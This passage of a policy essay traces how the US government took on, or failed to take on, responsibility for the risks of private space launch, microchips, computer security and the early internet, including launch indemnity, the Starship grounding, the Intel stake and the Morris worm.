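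An agency was therefore responsible for the risks of private launches about two years after the first flight, even though no deaths had prompted Congress to act. Companies wanted a regulator because dealing with one agency was easier than dealing with 18. Their support helps explain both how quickly Congress acted and why the agency's mandate favored them.

For several years the department had almost nothing to regulate, because the government subsidized Shuttle launches and private rockets could not compete on price. The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. That August, Reagan restricted NASA's commercial launches to satellites that needed the Shuttle's unique abilities or raised unusual foreign policy concerns. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Should Give a Green Light to Private Space Launchers* says that NASA cast the only dissenting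 vote when a cabinet council backed the new launch policy. Heritage was campaigning for private launch, but its claim is plausible because NASA stood to lose customers.

Space Services made the first licensed launch, a suborbital science flight, in March 1989, and McDonnell Douglas launched the first licensed rocket to orbit that August. As with nuclear power, the government required licenses before companies had an established business to protect.

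In November 1995 the licensing office moved from the transportation secretary's staff to the FAA. The following year, after a fatal airline crash, Congress removed promoting aviation from the FAA's main duties but kept the agency's duty to promote space launches.

### Why the state could not disown private launches

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own. The country must authorize and continually supervise the companies' activities, even if it wants no part in private spaceflight. Article VII makes a country liable for damage an object causes to other countries if the country launched the object, paid for the launch, or provided the territory or site.

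Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching country must pay for damage its debris causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was at fault. If the debris damages another country's satellite in orbit, that country has to prove fault. Governments bring the claims, and a launching country's own citizens cannot use the convention against it. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor aboard scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981.

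Under the space treaties, a private launch from Texas exposes the US government to foreign claims, which gives it a reason to license launches whether or not the technology began as a missile. But governments did nearly all the launching when the treaties were negotiated. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, the United States wanted to leave room for companies, and they compromised by requiring governments to supervise their companies. The state's early dominance therefore shaped the rules before a private industry could lobby against them.

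### Who pays when a rocket falls

The treaties settle what the United States owes other countries, but not how it divides the cost with the company. Congress did that in amendments to the launch act in 1988, which adapted the idea behind the Price-Anderson Act into three layers:

1. The company buys insurance for claims by outsiders. The FAA sets the amount by estimating the maximum probable loss, which leaves out accidents with less than a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. The requirement cannot exceed $500 million, or whatever insurers will offer at a reasonable price if that is less.
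2. The federal government covers claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 money, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress must first appropriate the money, and the promise does not protect a company from the results of its own willful misconduct.
3. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

Suppose the FAA sets the maximum probable loss for a launch at $150 million, and the rocket then crashes into a chemical plant and causes $5 billion of damage to people and property nearby. The outcome depends heavily on Congress:

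| | Congress votes the money | Congress refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $150 million | $150 million |
| Taxpayers | $4 billion | Nothing |
| Company | $850 million | $4.85 billion |

If the company could not pay its share, the victims would bear the unpaid part. In the first column, taxpayers cover 80% of the damage and insurers 3%, because the insurance requirement does not account for the rarest and worst accidents. No American launch accident is known to have caused enough damage for federal coverage to apply.

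A victim's nationality could also affect compensation. SpaceX, the largest launch company, flies its Starship rocket from a Texas site a few miles from Mexico. If a Starship crashed in Mexico, the Mexican government could claim compensation from the United States without proving fault, and the Liability Convention sets no upper limit. An injured Texan would have to claim against the company, and payment would depend on its insurance, its assets or Congress.

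Congress meant the indemnity to help a new industry and has kept extending it, as SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification* recounts. The latest extension, which SpaceNews reported in December 2024, runs through September 2028. Reactor owners now fund their own second layer of coverage, but taxpayers still provide it for launch companies that are much richer than the firms of 1988. Supporters can reply that rival countries protect their launch companies too, and that the indemnity has so far cost almost nothing.

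### Passengers and activities in orbit

The FAA protects people on the ground far more than people on board. In 2004 Congress barred it from setting rules to protect passengers on private spacecraft unless a design or practice had already caused a death or serious injury, or come close to doing so. Companies must instead tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The ban, known as the "learning period", was supposed to last eight years, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, most recently to the end of 2027.

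The industry argues that rules would lock in today's designs before engineers know which are safest. This argument was persuasive in 2004, when only one private craft had carried people to space. It is less persuasive after more than two decades and the death of a pilot in a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. As a buyer, NASA can set safety requirements for the SpaceX capsules that carry its astronauts, but its contracts do not protect a tourist who books a different flight.

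Responsibility is also patchy once a spacecraft reaches orbit. According to a position paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, the FCC regulates radio frequencies, the Commerce Department regulates satellites that photograph the Earth, and the Transportation Department licenses launch and reentry (AIAA, 2025). Private space stations and craft that repair other satellites don't fit neatly into any of these categories, although the treaty requires continuing supervision. Agencies have partly filled the gap with powers meant for other purposes. In 2022, for instance, the FCC used its authority over radio to require many satellites to leave orbit within five years of finishing their work.

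The executive branch has since created a certification for new kinds of space mission. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that it could add to the paperwork and uncertainty it is supposed to reduce. The risk is real if companies need the certification in addition to their existing licenses.

### Starship and the power to stop a launch

The FAA used its powers after the first full test of Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed and the rocket began to tumble. The onboard destruct system took about 40 seconds to break it up. The engines shattered the concrete under the launch pad, scattering debris and starting a small fire in a nearby state park. Dust fell on a town about six miles away, but no one was hurt.

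The FAA grounded Starship until SpaceX had investigated the accident to the agency's satisfaction. In September the agency accepted a report listing 63 corrective actions, including a stronger pad and changes to the self-destruct system. The Fish and Wildlife Service also had to review the pad's new water system. The FAA issued a modified license on 15 November, and Starship flew again three days later, almost seven months after the first test.

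The FAA could therefore stop the country's most important launch company. But it had also licensed the flight from a pad that could not withstand the engines, and it relied on SpaceX to work out what had gone wrong. Delay appears to be a much stronger sanction than a fine. In 2024 the agency proposed penalties of $633,009 for alleged license violations in two other SpaceX launches, a trivial sum for the company.

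### Faster licenses and fewer suppliers

President Trump's order *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (White House, August 2025) called for a substantial increase in launches by 2030 and told the transportation secretary to "eliminate or expedite" environmental reviews. In July 2026, the FAA proposed easing these reviews (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*).

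The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* (November 2026) proposes that the FAA define when an operator need not abort a flight and let operators switch the abort system on and off mid-flight. The department also plans to hire more staff for the launch office and to overhaul the regulations in 2027. In October 2026, it had proposed combining three required safety analyses into one submission. A single submission and more staff could speed up licensing without weakening it. The abort proposals need more scrutiny because the abort system is the last protection for people under the flight path.

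According to *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026), one of two further proposals made in December would exclude launch companies' own staff from the calculation of possible harm from debris. This may be reasonable for workers who have other legal protection, but it would lower the calculated risk of some launches without changing the actual danger.

The government wants 1,000 launches a year by 2030 and 10,000 by 2035, compared with 217 American commercial launches in 2025. The FAA limits the risk of each launch, not the yearly total, to an expected 0.0001 deaths or serious injuries among the general public on the ground. If every launch reached that limit, the 2025 rate would produce one casualty every 46 years on average, and 10,000 launches a year would produce one every year. Many launches fall below the limit, so the real number should be lower. Keeping the total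 risk constant as launches increase would require a stricter limit for each flight, but current proposals mostly loosen the rules.

The government has a strong interest in quick approvals because it depends on the companies it licenses. NASA backed SpaceX early and gave it a $1.6 billion cargo contract in 2008, when the company was close to bankruptcy. SpaceX now uses most of its launches for its own Starlink internet satellites, so the government is still an important customer but no longer the only one.

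The U.S. Space Force has tried to avoid relying on a single supplier. In April 2025 it divided $13.5 billion in launch contracts among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance (ULA) and Blue Origin (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on its pad in May 2026. With ULA's Vulcan also grounded, the Space Force moved six missions to SpaceX in October (SatNews, 2026, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*). Vulcan failed again in November while carrying 40 Amazon satellites. This was the first mission ULA has lost, according to Aviation Week's *ULA’s Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*.

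Novelly (2026), in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*, reports that SpaceX intends to scale down Falcon 9, the rocket the military relies on most, in favor of Starship, which seems designed mainly for Starlink. Even before the November failure, the research firm Quilty Space expected a shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030.

A supplier that the state depends on can put pressure on it. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, then the only American craft taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The FAA can still ground SpaceX's rockets after an accident, but a long grounding would now delay military satellites as well as the company's own.

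The government retains one older form of control because Falcon 9 flies from federal ranges. *SpaceX Books $1.6B in Space Force Task Orders for 18 Falcon 9 Launches* (Smith, 2026) reports that all 18 missions will leave from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. But Starship's first launch site, like Conestoga's, is on private land in Texas.

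## Early computers and microchips: how the state went from sole buyer to minor customer

An integrated circuit, or microchip, is a complete electronic circuit on a single piece of material such as silicon. In 1962 federal agencies and their contractors bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold, but by 1968 their share had fallen to 37%. The government never owned the industry's factories or required a license to run one, as it did with reactors. Its influence over chipmakers came from its purchases and faded as other customers arrived.

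### Computers for the Army and the Air Force

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, because it needed tables for aiming artillery. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania began work under an Army contract in 1943, and the Army unveiled the machine in February 1946 after spending nearly $500,000. The two chief designers, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, soon left in a dispute with the university over patents and started a company. They were free to do so, although Congress made atomic energy a state monopoly in 1946. Their first UNIVAC went to another government customer, the Census Bureau, in 1951.

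Whirlwind, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began in 1944 as a flight simulator for the Navy. It became the first computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. The Navy was tiring of the cost when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The Air Force then adopted the design for SAGE, a new air-defense network whose computers combined radar reports into one picture of the sky and helped direct fighters toward intruders. Jay Forrester, who had led Whirlwind, held talks with five companies before IBM won the contract, according to History of Computer Communications.

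SAGE turned IBM into the leading computer company. IBM says in its history of the project that SAGE supplied 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and that more than 7,000 of its employees were involved by 1958. Most of IBM's income still came from punched-card machines, so the company as a whole depended much less on the Air Force. *History of Computing #1*, from Dr. Dobb's, estimates that IBM earned about $500 million from SAGE, but IBM's figures of 56 computers at $30 million each come to about $1.7 billion.

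IBM could sell to anyone what it had learned from SAGE, the Air Force's air-defense system. It improved SAGE's magnetic memory for a commercial computer, the IBM 704, and used the idea of linking distant terminals to a central computer when it worked on Sabre, an airline reservation system. The Air Force had paid for this training, but IBM's best customers would soon be banks, airlines and manufacturers.

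### The first customers for microchips

Private companies paid for the inventions behind the microchip. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone switches. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in the industry, reports that Bell Labs revealed the device to the armed forces only a week before the public announcement because it feared they would classify it. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first integrated circuit without government funding, although he had military customers in mind. The armed services were paying for other ways to shrink electronics at the time, but none of those led to the chip. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then worked out a version that could be mass-produced.

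Commercial buyers were skeptical of integrated circuits, or chips. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. The government took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype computer for guiding Apollo spacecraft to the Moon would use chips, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. NASA and the Air Force both needed light, reliable electronics and could pay high prices for them.

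The Apollo program was the first large customer for microchips. Its computer project needed 200,000 Fairchild chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. The Minuteman II missile had a larger effect on chip volume, because the Air Force was buying hundreds of missiles. Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom circuits in fall 1962, and by 1965 the missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of chips, the museum reports.

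The economist John Tilton assembled the purchase figures in a 1971 study, and Slomovic reproduces them:

| Year | Total US shipments | Shipments to the federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
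| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Tilton estimated the government's purchases for the first three years. Later histories repeat his table, so they do not confirm it independently. But in Texas Instruments' own data, military and aerospace customers made up 35% of all semiconductor sales in 1968, which makes his figure for that year plausible. The government's share of all semiconductors, including single transistors, peaked at 48% in 1960 and had fallen to 12% by 1977.

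Government purchases of chips rose almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, but private purchases rose from nothing to $197 million. Falling prices brought in the private buyers. NASA's designers at MIT paid Fairchild $43.50 each for 100 chips in February 1962 and $29.10 each for another 200 in April, according to EEJournal. By November 1965, a Fairchild chip with two simple logic circuits cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). The average price of a chip fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, which implies that annual sales rose from about 80,000 chips to 134 million.

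Chips get cheaper as companies make more of them, because engineers learn to get more working chips from each slice of silicon. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, the price of storing a given amount of data fell by about a third each time cumulative output doubled. By raising output, early military orders helped create the private market that later reduced the government's influence.

### Why buying power gives control

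A buyer's leverage depends on how much the seller would lose if the buyer left, compared with how much the buyer would lose without the product. If the buyer has no other source and the seller has plenty of other customers, the seller can set the terms.

Suppose a chipmaker has sales of $100 million a year, makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and has the same mix of customers as the industry. The government demands extra testing and inspection, which would cost the company $5 million a year. It also demands that the company keep its designs secret by giving up all private customers.

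| | 1962 | 1968 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government share of sales | 100% | 37% | 12% |
| Profit lost if the government leaves | $30 million | $11.1 million | $3.6 million |
| Cost of extra testing | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Profit lost by giving up private customers | None | $18.9 million | $26.4 million |

In 1962 the company would agree to both demands to keep its only customer. In 1968 it would still accept the testing, but secrecy would cost it more than losing the government's business. By 1977 it would refuse the testing too, unless the government paid at least $1.4 million extra. (The 1977 share is for all semiconductors, so the comparison is approximate.)

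If government and private sales are equally profitable, a company should refuse to give up its private customers once the government buys less than half of its output. By Tilton's figures, the government's share of the whole industry's output fell below half between 1966 and 1967. The military paid roughly twice the private price for semiconductors in the middle and late 1950s, and if its orders were also more profitable, the real turning point may have come later. But a company that expected private sales to boom would have resisted secrecy earlier.

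The government also came to depend on particular chips. In 1962 it could still have built guidance computers from separate transistors. Once engineers had designed Minuteman II around particular chips, going without them would have meant redesigning the system. The military limited its dependence on any one supplier by having a second company learn to make the same part. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders for national defense, even if the government is a minor customer.

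Four demands in particular depend on a buyer's importance to the seller:

- Specifications: The military needed parts that worked in extreme heat, and its orders helped shift the industry from germanium to silicon. A minor customer usually has to choose from products that companies designed for someone else.
- Second suppliers: A sole buyer can insist that a company teach a rival to make its product. New chip firms often agreed willingly, because customers were reluctant to rely on a small company. A successful company has much less reason to help a rival for the sake of a few percent of its sales.
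- Inspection: A sole buyer can send inspectors into the factory and have the production line changed. A minor customer can test the chips it receives, but it may have to pay for a separate line if it wants them made differently.
- Secrecy: A company with no private customers loses no sales by keeping a design secret. If most of its customers are private, secrecy could ruin it.

NASA and the Air Force used these terms to get chips that would not fail in flight, and had no reason to ask whether the same chips might cause harm in a bank or a power station.

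### The Pentagon as a minor customer

By the mid-1980s the military accounted for about 7% of US semiconductor sales. The military still wanted chips that could withstand radiation and that chipmakers would keep producing for as long as a weapon stayed in service, often decades. Many chipmakers no longer found this business worthwhile, and the chips in weapons fell behind those in commercial products.

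In 1979 the Department of Defense started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program to pay for chips it could not otherwise get. The program grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988. The department wanted participants to share their results with other defense contractors and to limit commercial sales, because it feared the Soviet Union would copy the technology, but the companies wanted to sell commercially and keep their results from rivals. IBM combined its VHSIC work with its own technology, which the department could not force it to share. Intel refused to take part and developed an advanced chip for the commercial market.

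The chips met their technical goals, but by April 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting new circuit cards that used them. Contractors blamed weapons managers for being unwilling to risk untried and expensive parts. The managers of Apollo and Minuteman had taken that risk twenty-five years earlier.

The government also began to support the industry as a whole. SEMATECH, a research consortium set up in 1987 to help American chipmakers compete with Japan, had 14 member companies. Slomovic reports that the government contributed $100 million a year and the members $150 million. Companies worried that the government would try to direct the research, while officials worried that the results would not meet military needs. Federal funding ended in 1996.

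In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry made buying commercial products the Pentagon's normal policy. He told the armed services to describe the performance they needed and to rely on commercial standards where possible. They could use detailed military specifications only as a last resort, and with a waiver. The change gave weapons designers access to newer and cheaper parts, but the Pentagon gave up much of its say over how companies made them.

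As chip production moved to Asia, American officials feared that someone might tamper with a chip during manufacture. From 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) paid IBM to make sensitive chips in secure American factories, and the Pentagon later accredited other trusted suppliers. But IBM was losing money on chipmaking, and in 2015 it paid GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, $1.5 billion to take over the factories. The Pentagon's orders were far too small to keep IBM in the business, so it had to arrange new security terms with a foreign-owned company.

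### The government as an Intel shareholder

In August 2025 the U.S. government became one of Intel's largest shareholders. Intel is the only American company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processor chips in the United States. Under the terms Intel announced, the government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company, in exchange for $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Of this, $5.7 billion came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Department of Defense.

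*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) uses court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit to describe how the Commerce Department got its deal with Intel. A department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. The lawyer accepted that Intel's board could refuse, but warned of consequences he could not predict. According to its minutes, the board found the proposed terms unattractive. It approved the deal two days later.

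The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in April 2026 and accuses the board of giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the money. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), the Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. Even if Intel's lawyers are right, the board was bargaining with a government that was holding back $8.9 billion. That money and the government's political favor gave it leverage, since its chip purchases alone would never have persuaded Intel to give up a tenth of its stock.

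The government's shares in Intel brought it little control. It has no seat on the board and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion in grants or share in the resulting profits. Its main protection is a warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories but does not let officials decide what the factories make.

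The government's stake in Intel has been a good but volatile investment. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values it at about $61 billion at Intel's record closing price in June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November. It was worth close to $25 billion at the end of November, almost three times the original price.

The Commerce Department, which holds the government's Intel shares, also administers the export controls on advanced chips. It therefore has a financial interest in a company whose foreign sales it can restrict, and in how that company's competitors fare. The government has made similar deals with other companies. 吳 (2026), in *美政府企業持股規模擴大 英特爾部位市值逾400億美元*, cites Fortune's count of about 30 federal equity deals, originally worth $26.7 billion, across at least four agencies. No single body manages or discloses them all.

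### Who was responsible for computer security

When the government bought most computers, their failures mainly threatened the government itself, and it could deal with them through its contracts. The danger to other people grew as businesses began to depend on computers and outsiders could reach them by telephone. By then the government was a minor customer, and it had no existing safety agency whose authority it could easily extend to private computers.

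The military recognized early that shared computers posed a security risk. In the late 1960s many people could use one computer at the same time, and ARPANET, the Pentagon's research network, was about to link such machines. A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported to the Pentagon in February 1970 that existing technology could not protect secrets on a system open to users without security clearances. The report dealt with classified information on defense systems and was itself classified until 1975, so companies whose computers had the same weaknesses could not read it.

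After watching *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, President Reagan asked his advisers whether a hacker could get into sensitive government systems. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) retells the story from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. On 17 September 1984, Reagan tried to put one agency in charge of protecting these systems by signing National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It gave the NSA's director the leading role in protecting government computers and communications that handled sensitive information.

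The NSA had sought this role. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. According to the memo, it made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems and removed the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. The memo exaggerates the directive's legal force, because the NSA could advise private companies but could not make them comply.

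The NSA was a reasonable choice in one respect, because it knew more about computer security than any other agency. The GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, called the directive a positive step toward protecting classified and sensitive information. But the NSA is a secretive military agency that also spies on foreign communications, so it can benefit from weaknesses in the kinds of equipment it is supposed to secure. It was also an awkward choice to supervise tax or health records.

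These worries grew in October 1986, when NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), issued under the directive, extended protection to federal information that was not secret. Around the same time, officials asked commercial database companies about foreigners' access to their services. Librarians, businesses and members of Congress objected, and the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

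Congress then divided the responsibility through the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law on 8 January 1988. The act assigned the National Bureau of Standards to develop security standards for federal computers, while the NSA kept responsibility for classified and military systems. Later that year Congress renamed the bureau the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

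The NSA stayed involved in civilian work. NIST had far fewer security experts than the NSA, and in 1989 it signed an agreement that gave the NSA a large say in NIST's standards, including those for encryption. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan's directive with one that limited the NSA's leading role to national security systems.

The Computer Security Act came 42 years after the Army unveiled ENIAC, and it made NIST only partly responsible for the risks of insecure computers. NIST could write standards for civilian agencies but could not punish an agency that neglected them. Its authority over companies was weaker still. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a report by the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, includes a clause that allowed NIST to help the private sector only "upon request". A company could sell an insecure computer without anyone's permission,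 and its contracts usually left the customer to bear the loss.

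## The internet: a public network sold to industry without a security owner

The federal government paid for the early internet networks and, through contractors, ran the most important ones from 1969 to 1995, though people often class the internet as a private technology because companies own almost all of it today. No agency was in charge of the internet's security during those 26 years, which suggests that building a technology does not make the state responsible for its risks. The companies that took over inherited no general duty to keep the network secure.

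### A network for researchers

The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, set up ARPANET in 1969 to test packet switching. This method breaks a message into small pieces, sends them separately and reassembles them at the other end. Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts company, built the machines that directed the traffic. In the 1970s DARPA paid for the development of the Internet protocols, a common set of rules that let separate networks exchange messages.

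By 1983 ARPANET was so busy that the Department of Defense moved its operational military traffic to a separate network, Milnet. It already kept its classified systems on physically isolated networks. Because the military had its own networks to protect, it probably had less reason to worry about the one it left to researchers.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, became the main civilian sponsor. In 1986 it funded NSFNET, a backbone (main long-distance network) that linked six supercomputing centers and soon connected hundreds of campuses. Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, ran the backbone from 1987 with IBM and the telephone company MCI. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the internet grew from about 50 networks in late 1983 to more than 500 by the end of 1988. Federal agencies had put in about $50 million by one estimate, and universities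 had spent hundreds of millions on local and regional networks. The government ran the core of the internet but did not own most of the computers attached to it.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It exploited flaws in a common mail program and a common program for looking up other users. It also guessed weak passwords and spread quickly within local networks because many computers accepted logins from trusted machines without a password. By morning it had reached thousands of machines, including some on Milnet. The worm destroyed no files, but it made so many copies of itself that computers became very slow.

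No one knows how many computers the worm infected, partly because no organization had the job of counting. Newspapers reported 6,000, a figure that assumed the 10% infection rate MIT estimated for its own machines held for all 60,000 computers on the internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought the number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

University programmers worked out how to stop the worm, with little help from the government. People who found it did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs for both flaws within two days, but a month later several software vendors had still not supplied their own. One vendor told GAO that a single flaw could require about 12 different repairs, and that sending a repair to thousands of customers could cost millions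 of dollars.

Within two weeks DARPA had created the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a five-person center at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 100 specialists on call. CERT could coordinate the response to an attack and recommend precautions, but GAO noted that it had "no authority", and no other body had it either. The Computer Security Act covered only federal computers, not those of universities or companies. A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under a 1986 law against computer fraud, but the vendors and universities had no legal duty to fix the weaknesses he had used.

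This is strong evidence that a state can build a technology without making anyone responsible for its risks. The Atomic Energy Commission had a duty to keep its material safe, whereas DARPA's job was to do research, and it deliberately left security to each computer's owner. One DARPA official told GAO that this decentralization gave the internet the flexibility to grow. GAO accepted that this had been true in the past, but concluded that the network now needed a central body for security and asked the president's science adviser to arrange one among the agencies that funded the network.

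### How the government left

NSF's acceptable use policy barred commercial traffic from its backbone, NSFNET. In March 1991 NSF relaxed the policy to admit the research arms of companies if they were engaged in "open scholarly communication and research", according to Living Internet. The same year, commercial networks set up their own exchange to pass traffic to one another without using NSFNET. In 1992 Congress allowed NSF to support networks that also carried a substantial amount of other traffic.

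The National Science Foundation (NSF) published a draft plan for its withdrawal in 1992 and invited bids in May 1993. Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) lists the contracts that followed in early 1994. Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore would run access points where commercial backbones could exchange traffic. Merit and an institute at the University of Southern California would run a shared service for routing information, and MCI would build a faster network for research. Universities and regional networks bought service from companies, without any government auction of the internet. NSF turned off its own backbone at midnight on 30 April 1995, according to its *NSFNET Backbone Decommissioned* (1995).

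The companies then made their own agreements for connecting with one another. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, whose author studied these agreements for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2000, attributes their lack of regulation to NSF's choices, which influenced the FCC's decision not to regulate internet services. Kesan and Shah, in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, accept that privatization was right but criticize how officials did it. They argue that NSF favored its existing contractors, made important decisions without public input, and left a few large firms in control of the backbone market.

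The government kept control of names and addresses for longer. The domain name system translates names such as nasa.gov into the numerical addresses that computers use. A single file, the root, sits at the top of the system, and Froomkin (2000) calls control of it a "singular power in cyberspace". In 1998 the Commerce Department chose a new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to coordinate the system, but kept the right to approve changes to the root. Kehl (2015) told a House committee that about 1.8 billion people had come online since 2004, the vast majority of them outside the United States, which made one government's oversight harder to justify. The department let its contract with ICANN expire on 1 October 2016.

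| Task | Under the government | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance traffic | NSF's backbone, run by contractors | Commercial networks, from 1995 |
| Exchanging traffic between networks | NSF's acceptable use policy | Private agreements |
| Names and addresses | Federal contractors | ICANN from 1998, without US oversight from 2016 |
| Security of the whole network | No one | No one |

### Oversight or choice

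The lack of a security duty was partly a habit left over from the research network. NSF was a science funder with no power to regulate telephone companies, and Congress gave it little guidance. The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 required a planned national research network to encourage competition and private investment. Its only security requirement was that existing laws continue to apply, and those laws imposed almost no duties on private networks. GAO had already warned officials about this gap in 1989.

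Later in the decade the government made light regulation its stated policy, so leaving security to companies was by then a choice. In 1996 Congress declared in Section 230 of the Communications Act that the internet market should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". President Clinton's framework for electronic commerce, published in July 1997, began with the principle that the private sector should lead.

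The choice let anyone start an internet business without asking permission, and it avoided detailed security rules that, if written in 1995, would have been out of date within a few years. But a basic duty to repair known flaws would still be useful today. In late 1988, soon after the worm, intruders broke into two research institutions through a flaw that Berkeley had already sent out a fix for. In 2024, Chinese hackers got into the country's largest telephone companies in much the same way.

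### The search for an owner

In July 1996 Clinton set up a commission on threats to critical infrastructure, meaning systems the country cannot do without, such as telecommunications and electricity. According to the executive order, quoted in the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, government and industry had to work together because companies owned and operated many of these systems.

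The resulting directive, the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), known as PDD-63, set a goal of being able to protect critical infrastructure from serious deliberate attack within five years. It called for "clear accountability" within the government but divided the work among agencies. The Commerce Department became the contact for information and communications companies, the FBI ran a warning center, and the Department of Defense kept its role in emergency communications. None of them gained power over private networks. The directive made market incentives "the first choice", reserved regulation for a "material failure of the market", and preferred that companies participate voluntarily.

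After the September 2001 attacks, the government began to gather these offices into one department. The Congressional Research Service (2002) described the plan for an infrastructure protection division in the new Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003. In November 2018 Congress turned the division's successor into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This gave it a clearer name and higher status, but no general power to set security rules for private networks. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw, but it can usually only advise a telephone company to do so.

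Each of these bodies asked for cooperation mainly because no statute let it demand more. Officials also need information that only companies have, and a company may hide a break-in from an agency that could punish it. A 2015 law therefore protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew the law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

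Voluntary cooperation works best when a company suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. A telephone company pays for better security, but if foreign spies listen to its customers' calls, the customers and the government suffer most of the harm. The company may therefore spend too little on security even if its managers understand the danger.

### Hijacking the internet's routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each with its own blocks of numerical addresses. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), every network announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and the neighbors pass the announcement on. Routers, the machines that direct traffic, choose among the routes they receive. BGP has no built-in check that an announcement is true.

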